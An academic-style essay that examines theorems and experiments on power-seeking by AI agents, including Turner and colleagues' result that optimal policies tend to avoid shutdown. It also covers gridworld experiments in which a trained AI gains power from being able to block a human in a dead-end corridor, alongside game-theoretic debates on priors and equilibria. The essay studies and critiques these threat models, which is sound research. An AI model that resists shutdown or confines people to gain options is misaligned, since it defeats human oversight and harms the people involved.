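Suppose first that the agent cannot seize anything. The rival gets 2 by trusting and 1 by arming, so it trusts, and the agent gets 2. Now suppose the agent has a weapon. If the rival trusts it, the agent gets 3 by seizing and only 2 otherwise, so it seizes and the rival gets nothing. The rival foresees this and arms, which leaves each of them with 1. The agent is one unit worse off with the weapon, even though it never uses it.

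This loss can't occur in a model with a fixed rival. If the rival always trusts, the weapon raises the agent's result from 2 to 3. If the rival always arms, the agent gets 1 with or without the weapon. The weapon does no harm against each fixed policy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say. The loss arises because the rival trusts the agent only if it is unarmed, so the weapon moves the agent from one environment to another.

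If the rival can see the weapon, the model would only need to let a region's next state depend on the agent's pool of resources. The agent would foresee that the weapon makes the rival arm, so it would leave the weapon alone or get rid of it in public. A utility-maximising agent would then have a reason to refuse a resource it could take without giving anything up.

If the rival responds to the agent's plans, the agent has a further possibility, which is to keep the weapon and be the kind of agent that doesn't use it. Suppose that the rival can read the agent's policy and that the agent trades with probability *p*. Trusting is worth 2p to the rival, so it trusts whenever *p* is above one half. The agent then gets

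2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

An agent that always trades gets 2, while one that trades slightly more than half the time gets almost 2.5. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes the rival's behaviour as given would seize whenever it could, and do worse as a result. The rival also switches abruptly between trusting and arming when the agent's probability of trading crosses one half, so even this simple case violates the smoothness condition that Arora needs for learning.

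The example bears on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument with Waser and Hall. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade until it can gain more by force. This is right if the agent's partner has already brought its goods to market. But a partner that expects force may not come, and then the agent gains nothing from either trade or seizure. A capable agent therefore has a reason to limit its own power to seize, but only while the other side can protect itself. If the agent could take 3 whether or not the rival armed, having the weapon would not harm the agent.

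## What do the two-agent versions of power-seeking results show?

Whether a weapon adds to an agent's power depends on how its rivals respond. The most influential theorems on power-seeking in AI leave out rivals. Later attempts to include them had to start by defining power in settings where other agents also make choices.

### POWER for one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They write their measure of it as POWER, in capitals. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process and collects a reward in each state it visits. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted, and one with γ close to 0 cares about little beyond its next step. Let V*(s, R) be the most discounted reward that an agent with reward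 function R can expect from state *s* onwards. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

where E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which stands for the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts the reward in *s* itself because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent can immediately move to whichever of two states has the higher reward and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

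Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Here "most" means that, of all the ways to reshuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least half of those that favour one of two actions over the other favour the action with more options. The proof pairs each reshuffling that favours the action with fewer options with one that favours the other action. If the actions are going left and going right, and the states on the right include a copy of everything on the left, then swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right, so those favouring left can never be a majority.

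The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this proportion is at least three quarters in a small environment of this kind. The earlier paper had proved only that it is at least half.

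An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals.

None of these theorems involves a second agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Turner is less guarded in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the theorems, and argues that agents with misspecified goals will compete with people for resources because "there are only so many resources to go around". That premise is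 plausible, but it isn't part of the theorems.

### Which equilibrium?

A single agent may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, so V* is a definite number. This is no longer true with two agents. Suppose that A and B reach a well at the same time, and each can push ahead or wait. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is A's reward, and the second is B's.

| | B pushes ahead | B waits |
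|---|---|---|
| A pushes ahead | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In one Nash equilibrium A pushes ahead and B waits, in another B pushes ahead and A waits, and in a third each pushes ahead with probability one half and has an expected reward of 1.5. A's reward from playing optimally against an optimal opponent is therefore 3, 1 or 1.5, depending on the equilibrium. Averaging over many possible goals doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it can arise for each goal.

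Turner at first considered measuring an agent's power by what it could achieve if the others did all they could to stop it, but decided this wasn't quite right. In the well example, this measure would put A's power at 1, as if B cared only about thwarting A.

Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post written with Turner in 2021, instead holds everyone's strategy fixed. Chance first gives each player a *type*, which determines its reward function. The players know their own types and the probabilities of the others' types, and they all act at once. Write σ for the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's strategy except player *i*'s. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player *i* can expect from action aᵢ when its type is tᵢ. Then

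POWER(i, σ) = E[ max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

where the maximum is over the player's actions and E is the average over its types. At the well, A's POWER is 3 if B's strategy is to wait and 1 if B's strategy is to push ahead. A's own strategy makes no difference, because the definition asks how well A could do, not how well it does. In effect, each player in turn gets a single-agent problem with all the others absorbed into its environment.

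### The constant-sum theorem

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* whatever happens, so one player can gain only what others lose. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in any such game

Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

and that the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Let uᵢ be the reward that player *i* in fact expects when everyone follows σ. Whatever its type, the player's best action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions its strategy selects. Averaging over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ uᵢ. Adding this up over all the players gives

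Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ = c

because the rewards sum to *c* in every outcome and therefore also on average. The two sides are equal only if POWER(i, σ) = uᵢ for every player. That is exactly the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

Stavrianos and Turner use chess as an example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and ties counted as wins for Black, so the two scores always sum to 0. In a game between two beginners, each could win by playing perfectly against the other's weak strategy, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both already play perfectly, one of them is bound to win, so that player has a POWER of 1 and the other has −1, for a total of 0.

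They conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, which fits Turner's earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. But the proof supports a narrower reading. It shows that total POWER exceeds *c* by exactly the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. This excess measures mistakes that nobody has yet exploited, while the total payoff stays the same.

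Total POWER can also rise when a player gets better at the game. In the example of the raider and the guard, the two stores are worth 3 and 1, and the raider's haul is the guard's loss, so their payoffs sum to 0. Suppose the raider goes to the rich store a quarter of the time, as it would in equilibrium, but the guard protects that store with probability 0.8 instead of the equilibrium 0.75. The raider could get 0.8 by always going to the poor store, and the guard can't reduce its loss below 0.75, so total POWER is 0.05. If the raider then notices the guard's error and goes to the poor store every time, its haul rises from 0.75 to 0.8. But the guard could now lose nothing by always protecting the poor store, so its POWER rises from −0.75 to 0 and total POWER rises to 0.8. Total POWER falls only if the players get closer to equilibrium, and learning to exploit a particular opponent can take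 them further away.

One commenter on the post found the theorem "pretty obvious", since playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that it had not been obvious in advance. Turner had expected total POWER to stay constant whatever the players did, and was glad to have a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. The commenter was then somewhat more enthusiastic. Another commenter disliked the implication that a group has more total power when everyone in it plays badly, and suggested measuring "useful power", equal to each player's share of the total. Turner answered that everyday intuitions about power are wrong here, and that forcing the total to be constant would be misleading. Turner's defence works if POWER means what each player could do alone, but not if it means what they could all do together, because the two beginners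 can't both win.

The theorem also covers only constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It does not cover a prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource, for example, where the two rewards add up to 6 if both players hold back, 5 if only one grabs and 2 if both grab. If both hold back, each could get 5 by grabbing instead, so total POWER is 10. At the equilibrium, where both grab, total POWER is 2. POWER falls in this game too, but so does the total reward, which cannot happen in a constant-sum game.

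The other extreme is a game in which all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total POWER would then equal the sum of the most each player could get. As stated, this fails if the players settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose that two friends get 2 each if they meet at the park, 1 each if they meet at the station and nothing if they miss each other. If both plan to go to the station, neither can do better by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of 1 although the best case is 2. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats pure conflict and identical rewards as limiting cases of a general link between how far players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is. When a reader asked whether the scarcity result held outside constant-sum games, the reply was that this was still a conjecture.

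### A frozen human and an optimising AI

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo avoided the ambiguity in another way in experiments they published in 2022. They used *gridworlds*, simple environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell. With a single agent on a 3 by 3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre, which is close to every other cell. In a maze, short-sighted agents have the most POWER at junctions, while far-sighted agents have the most near the middle of the whole maze. POWER is therefore concentrated in fewer places for far-sighted agents. Harris and Suo took this as only a hint that several such agents would compete for those places.

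They then put two agents on the same grid, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI, and followed four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Train the human on its reward function while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and train the AI on its own reward function against that policy.
4. Measure how much discounted reward each agent then gets from every starting state.

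Averaging over many draws gives each agent's POWER in each state. Only one agent learns at a time, so both training steps are ordinary single-agent problems and there is no need to choose an equilibrium. Harris and Suo justify the training order by differences in learning speed. People learn so much faster than evolution that nature seems to stand still to them, and a powerful AI might learn so much faster than people that people seem to stand still to it.

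Harris and Suo compared the two agents' POWER across the 81 joint states of the 3 by 3 grid, where each agent can be in any of nine cells. When the agents always had the same reward function, they had equal POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.9206) than when their positions were swapped (0.9139), because the AI made better use of the central position on behalf of both. When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. States that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, though neither had any goal of harming the other and they could pass through each other freely. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

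The result depends heavily on what the agents' goals are about. Harris and Suo drew a separate random reward for every joint state, that is, for every pair of positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards. Each agent therefore cares where the other one stands, even though their preferences about it are unrelated. If each had cared only about its own cell, neither could have affected the other. Each agent's POWER would have depended only on its own position, and the correlation across the 81 states would have been exactly zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents with unrelated preferences over the same things than about agents with unrelated interests.

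Harris and Suo also measured how much agreement it takes to remove the conflict. They gave the agents identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise, so that probability equals the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2. This corresponds to an AI that has a one in five chance of sharing the human's goals completely and otherwise has unrelated ones, not an AI whose goals always overlap slightly with the human's. Harris and Suo warn that the curve depends strongly on this way of mixing the two cases. They also say that reward correlation is no use as a real-world measure of alignment, since the AI's highest rewards could coincide with the human's lowest even when the overall correlation is high.

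### Physical interaction in the maze

In the last part of the series, Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 joint states. When the agents had independent goals, their POWER was again negatively correlated. Harris and Suo then prevented the agents from occupying the same cell, which reduced the number of joint states to 930. This change had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

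Short-sighted agents became less misaligned. Both had less POWER when they were next to each other, because they got in each other's way, so both had reason to keep their distance. The correlation was still negative, but weaker than before.

Far-sighted agents became more misaligned because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit, and in those states the human's POWER was low. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, which surprised them. Standing in the exit leaves the AI with fewer options, and Harris noted in a reply to a reader that the AI had more POWER when it could block the exit than when it was blocking it.

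This is the closest of these results to a fight over a resource. A far-sighted agent with no goal of harming the other still gains from being able to confine it. But the example involves only one corridor in one maze, and Harris and Suo describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

### What the freezing builds in

In Harris and Suo's model, the human learns a policy while the AI moves at random, then has to use that policy against an AI trained to do as well as possible against it. The human's POWER is what this policy earns, while the AI's POWER is the most it could earn. Part of the conflict they measured could therefore come from the human's inability to respond to the trained AI.

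The raider and guard example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the human is the guard. The human's best policy against a raider that picks a store at random is to protect the rich store every time. The AI raider then always goes to the poor store and takes 1, instead of the 3/4 it would get in equilibrium. If the human is the raider, the human learns to go to the rich store every time. The AI guard always protects that store, so the human gets nothing instead of 3/4.

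The results also depend on how the AI moves in the first stage, while the human is learning. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that the human ended up easier to exploit if the AI followed a fixed, predictable policy instead of moving at random. They reported only results with random moves, and recommended that others study the effect systematically.

Harris and Suo are open about what their setup leaves out. When a reader asked about chess and Go, where a strong position is valuable because it lets a player answer whatever the opponent does, they replied that their definition was of little use for analysing two roughly equal opponents. Another reader asked about two agents that want to build the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might protect itself and gather resources to make sure the house gets built, and they could end up fighting despite having the same goal.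 Harris and Suo answered that this problem doesn't arise in their model, because the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy and the human learns without ever considering that the AI exists.

Freezing also hides the advantage of giving up an option. A reader of the series described a car sale in which buyer and seller would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public commitment to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best choice is to accept that price. The buyer gets a better deal by having fewer options, but, as with the weapon, only because the other side responds. Harris replied that whether such a sacrifice helps depends on the context, and that it is valuable to keep the option of making one.

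### Random goals and real ones

The two-agent results fill part of a gap that Thorstad identifies in the single-agent theorems. Thorstad argues that even if power would help agents achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad objects that this matters only once an agent is already trying to do something that people would want to stop. Getting from keeping options open to disempowering people requires a further argument, which might even support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. The corridor is an example of the missing step, since the AI there gains POWER from being able to restrict someone else,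 but it doesn't show that a real agent would go to catastrophic lengths to do so.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland and letting it go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then we learn little about what the agent will do by counting the states on each side. Harris and Suo's experiments are open to the same objection, because they draw a separate reward for each of the 81 pairs of positions and so treat every pair as a different thing to care about.

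Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled goals reveal much about real agents. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, we can imagine someone with the values swapped, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to have learned enough about morality that it couldn't easily have had swapped values either. As evidence, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. A familiar reply, found in Turner's thesis, is that knowing what people want doesn't make a system do it. Turner and colleagues do accept the more general point that some reshufflings are more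 likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

Tarsney proves that the choice of distribution matters even for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leave each of the others at 1/12. An agent that assigns 0 to one disastrous outcome and 1 to each of the others gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the disaster, but only 11/12 by making another outcome likelier. An agent that wants just one outcome, and assigns 1 to it and 0 to the others, gets 1/4 by making it likelier and only 1/9 by ruling out another. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, so no complete ranking of situations by power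 can predict the choice in every case.

POWER does rank the two options once someone supplies a distribution over goals. If each outcome's utility is a separate random number between 0 and 1, the average best result is about 0.57 for making one outcome likelier and 0.55 for ruling one out. If most agents were easy to please, the order would reverse. Turner and colleagues point out that a suitable distribution gives even the shutdown state the maximum POWER. The two-agent case requires a distribution over pairs of goals, which also determines how much the agents' interests conflict.

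The problem is smaller for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless seeking it has serious downsides or the agent expects to do very well without it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power. Seeking more power there is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. Harris and Suo's AI, which learns after the human has stopped, is much closer to the dominant agent than to one among many equals.

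One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would accept any other toppings that one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings. In Stavrianos and Turner's terms, each has the highest possible POWER because the others' strategies are to defer. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to defer, Tarsney thinks their power would have to be at least partly rivalrous, since one person can be sure of getting anchovies only if nobody else can veto them. Tarsney leaves open the question of when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

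## Is it enough to assign probabilities to what the others will do?

The two-agent versions of POWER hold every other player's strategy fixed, and the agent in the resource model knows exactly how each region will respond. A real agent seldom knows what its rivals will do. It could still assign a probability to each of their possible moves and pick the action with the highest expected utility, as a farmer might do with the weather when deciding what to plant. If this is enough, a single-agent model that includes chance can also cover rivals.

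### Robinson Crusoe and the market

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it was not enough to assign probabilities to what the others will do. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) contrasts Robinson Crusoe with a participant in a "social exchange economy". Crusoe has certain wants and goods, and he controls everything that determines how well the goods satisfy the wants. He faces an ordinary maximum problem, which may be hard to compute but raises no conceptual difficulty. The weather may spoil his harvest, but it follows fixed statistical laws, so he can use its probabilities to maximise his average result.

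A trader tries to maximise a result that depends partly on what other people do, while they try to maximise results that depend partly on what the trader does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They deny that assigning probabilities to the others' actions removes the difficulty, though it does for the weather. The facts Crusoe deals with are "dead", because none of them reflects another person's intentions. A trader acts on expectations about people whose own actions reflect what they expect of the trader. Their choices therefore cannot "be described by statistical assumptions", and a correct method has to include an attempt to understand the principles that guide them.

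Critics had already complained that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, escapes advertising, custom and imitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set this complaint aside because they doubted that such influences change the form of the problem. They also argued that adding goods only makes Crusoe's calculation longer, while adding a second person makes it a different kind of problem. By this standard, the agent in the resource model faces the same kind of problem as Crusoe, no matter how many regions the model has.

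In a very large market, a trader might again face a maximisation problem like Crusoe's, because one trader among thousands has almost no effect on prices and can treat them as fixed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that large numbers would simplify the problem in this way, but said that nobody had proved it. The simplification could also fail if the thousands combined into a few large groups, such as cartels or trade unions.

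### A degree of belief about anything

Whether one can describe a rival's choice statistically depends on what a probability is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern chose to treat probability as "frequency in the long run" when they explained how to measure utility. On that interpretation, a rival's single decision in new circumstances has no obvious probability.

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) examined how game theory changes if a probability is instead a person's degree of belief. Their paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reprinted in 1999, opens with the passage about frequency. A person can have a degree of belief about anything, including what an opponent will do on a single occasion. A player with such beliefs about an opponent's moves can calculate the expected utility of each of their own moves and choose the best.

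In the game of the raider and the guard, the raider gets 3 from the rich store or 1 from the poor one if the guard is at the other store. A raider that thinks the guard protects the rich store with probability 0.9 expects 0.3 from the rich store and 0.9 from the poor one, so it chooses the poor one. If it puts the probability at 0.6, it expects 1.2 from the rich store and 0.6 from the poor one, so it chooses the rich one. Nash equilibrium selects one of the infinitely many possible beliefs, a probability of 0.75, at which the raider expects the same from both stores.

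Bayesian decision theory doesn't require the raider to hold that belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi argues in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) that no standard of Bayesian rationality prescribes how players should arrive at probabilities for each other's choices. He treats whether an opponent is rational, or thinks the player is rational, as a question of fact, like what the opponent wants, and says players should use whatever evidence they have. If the guard is lazy and always stays at the store nearer its bed, a raider that knows this can do much better than the equilibrium haul of 3/4.

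Kadane and Larkey concluded that some of game theory's standard distinctions matter much less than they seem to, such as those between two players and many, or between pure conflict and partly shared interests. The distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more in their view, because earlier rounds are evidence about what the opponent will do in later ones.

### Harsanyi's reply

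The economist John Harsanyi had extended game theory to players who are unsure of each other's aims. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) objected that rejecting game theory's solutions means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that the theory can help people form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

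The objection has some force against the raider. Suppose the raider is certain that the guard will protect the rich store, and so plans to visit the poor one. A sensible guard would protect the rich store only if it thought the probability of a raid there was at least a quarter. So the raider must think the guard has misjudged the raider's plans. That may be true, but it is a specific claim about the guard, and the raider should have some reason to believe it.

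Kadane and Larkey gave a longer answer in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They argued that researchers often confuse normative statements, about what people should do, with positive ones, about what people do, and that this hinders both good advice and good predictions. Solution concepts are normative. Evidence that an opponent is rational is valuable to a player who has it, but a theorist cannot assume that every player has such evidence.

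*Management Science*, which had published the exchange, printed several further notes in 1983. In *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Roth and Schoumaker reconsidered the dispute in light of empirical results. Kahan, in *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins", but warned managers that their differences are substantive. Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* drew on the theory of competitive bidding and proposed models in which rivals act partly on rational analysis and partly on other factors. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires finding out how rational each rival is.

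### What rationality alone rules out

Harsanyi's objection can be made exact by assuming that all the players are rational and that this is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what this assumption implies.

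*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) defines rationalisable strategies for two players. A strategy is *justifiable* if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. It is *rationalisable* if that belief assigns positive probability only to strategies that are themselves justifiable, by beliefs that assign positive probability only to justifiable strategies, and so on. In the prisoner's dilemma, only grabbing is rationalisable.

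In other games it rules out almost nothing. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) uses a three-by-three version of an example of Bernheim's. To illustrate its payoffs, suppose that A has to move seven units of grain past B, a bandit. A can go through the north pass, the valley or the south pass, and B can wait at any of the three. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

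| | B waits north | B waits in the valley | B waits south |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| A goes through the valley | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| A goes south | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

In the only Nash equilibrium both choose the valley and get 3 each. But A can justify going north by a chain of beliefs:

1. A expects B to wait in the south.
2. A thinks B will wait there because B expects A to go south.
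3. A thinks B expects this because B thinks A expects B to wait in the north.
4. A thinks B thinks A expects this because B would wait in the north if B expected A to go north.

The chain has returned to A going north, so it can repeat forever without anyone making an irrational choice. The same loop justifies both passes for both players. Every strategy in the table is therefore rationalisable, and common knowledge of rationality excludes none of the nine outcomes.

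Bernheim suggests that the players might even like to avoid the equilibrium. If they keep to the passes and outguess each other equally often, they get 3.5 each on average instead of 3. But a player that thought its chances were equal would not stay at a pass, because it would get 5 in the valley. If A expects B to be at a pass, choosing a pass is worth the risk only if A is at least 5/7 (about 71%) sure of outguessing B. B needs the same confidence about A, and although each belief is consistent on its own, they cannot both be right.

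### What a shared prior adds

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, accepts Kadane and Larkey's starting point that players should assign probabilities to everything, including each other's choices. He objects that they ignored the fact that rational players must consider how others reason about them, and so concluded that theory was no guide to what players would expect.

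In Aumann's model, a state of the world specifies everything that any player might be unsure about, including what each player does. Each player knows its own action and perhaps some other facts. The players have a *common prior*, meaning they all assign the same probabilities to the states before receiving any information. Their probabilities can later differ, but only because they have learned different things.

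Aumann proves that if every player maximises its expected utility in every state, given what it knows in that state, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. It is as if a device drew a combination of actions at random and privately recommended to each player its own part, and no player expected to gain by departing from its recommendation while the others followed theirs.

A common prior determines the outcome of the grain game. Suppose each player compares what it got with what it would have got if it alone had switched to the valley.

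- If both are at passes, the player that lost would have got 5 more and the player that won would have got 2 less, for a total gain of 3.
- If one is at a pass and the other in the valley, the one at the pass would have got 1 more.
- If both are in the valley, neither has anything to switch.

The players' combined gain from switching is positive in every outcome except the last. With a common prior, they average over the same probabilities, so their expected gains must add up to a positive number unless both are certain to be in the valley. If the sum is positive, at least one player would do better by switching, which a rational player would already have done. A common prior therefore narrows the nine outcomes that rationality alone allows to the one where both players are in the valley.

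A common prior does not always lead to Nash equilibrium, though. In another of Aumann's examples, two players can each yield or press. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both press. If only one presses, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes in which somebody yields, with equal probability, and gives each player only its own instruction. A player instructed to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press, so it expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pressing. A player instructed to press knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 from pressing instead of 6 from yielding. Both therefore follow their instructions, and they average 5 each. In the Nash equilibrium in which they randomise independently, they average about 4.67 each.

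Aumann's account also changes the meaning of a mixed strategy. The guard may have chosen today's store for a private reason rather than by tossing a coin, and the probability of 3/4 describes only what the raider believes about that choice.

### Should rational players share a prior?

Aumann grants that the common prior is the only part of the model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. The argument for it is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann adds that economists nearly always assume it, and that theory yields little without it. In one of Aumann's games, whatever one player wins the other loses, yet without a common prior each can expect to win 3. Aumann thinks such beliefs hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to analyse.

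That is a good reason for a theorist to want a common prior, but it gives a player little reason to expect one, since opposing sides often both expect to win. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it.

Nau and McCardle try to derive the common prior from a weaker assumption. They imagine an observer who bets with the players. By going north, A shows that it prefers the payoffs of going north to those of the valley, so it should accept a bet that swaps one for the other. B should accept similar bets. With the right bets, the observer wins 3 units if both players are at passes and 1 if only one is, and never loses. Players who avoid giving an observer such a riskless profit must act as if they had a common prior.

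But the observer profits from the two players combined. A and B each accept bets that look favourable by their own beliefs, and in the grain game the player that guesses correctly makes money. A has no clear reason to change its beliefs to prevent a loss that it expects B to bear, particularly if the two are enemies.

Bernheim thinks it is a matter of psychology whether players expect an equilibrium. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two locals generally succeed by going to Grand Central Station, and two tourists by going to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habits, neither place stands out. To predict where the other person will go, each needs to know where that person comes from and what that person knows about them, which can't be derived from the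 axioms of rational choice.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Statisticians have turned Kadane and Larkey's position into a working method, *adversarial risk analysis*, for problems such as auctions, business competition and counterterrorism. Banks, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, explains that the analyst takes one party's side and uses only that party's beliefs, instead of trying to solve everyone's problem at once. The party chooses the action *d* that maximises

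Σₐ π(a) · Σₛ p(s | d, a) · u(d, a, s)

where π(a) is its probability that the opponent chooses action *a*, p(s | d, a) is the probability of outcome *s* given both actions, and *u* is its own utility. Ordinary risk analysis supplies *p*, and the party knows *u*. The hard part is π.

Banks illustrates the method with a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Daphne wants to predict the bid of her rival, Apollo, so she models how he will choose it. She thinks he regards her as someone who bids without much strategy, and that he believes a bid of *y* dollars has a (*y*/200)⁹ chance of beating hers. His best bid would then be 90% of what the book is worth to him. Daphne doesn't know that value, but thinks it lies between $140 and $200 and is most likely around $170, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely around $153. If the book is worth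 $180 to her, her best bid is about $158, which she thinks has a two-thirds chance of winning.

Daphne reached this definite answer without finding an equilibrium. But if Apollo bids what the book is worth to him, a bid of $158 wins only about 18% of the time, and Daphne should have bid about $167. Banks recommends giving a probability to each way Apollo might choose his bid. Apollo might bid without strategy, look for an equilibrium, or reason about Daphne to some particular depth. Daphne can then average the predictions, but she still has to choose the probabilities that weight them.

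Banks quotes an objection that the game theorist Roger Myerson made in 1991. A player may try to predict his opponents by imagining their situations, but then he realises that they can't choose until they have predicted him. He therefore has to know what an intelligent person would expect him to do, "which is, of course, the problem that he started with". Myerson thought this would force the player to give up on separate prediction and solve all the players' problems together.

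Adversarial risk analysis usually stops the regress. In *level-k* reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Daphne is at level 2. Each further level requires more beliefs about the utilities, probabilities and expectations that the players attribute to each other. At the lowest level, the analyst estimates behaviour directly from past data or expert opinion.

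The prediction can depend on the level at which the reasoning stops. In the grain game, suppose a level-0 A goes north out of habit. A level-1 B waits in the north, a level-2 A goes south, a level-3 B waits in the south, and a level-4 A goes north again. The prediction never settles as levels are added, because it follows the same loop that makes every strategy rationalisable. It also depends on how level 0 behaves. If a level-0 A instead picks one of its three routes at random, B does best to wait in the valley, and the players choose the valley at every higher level.

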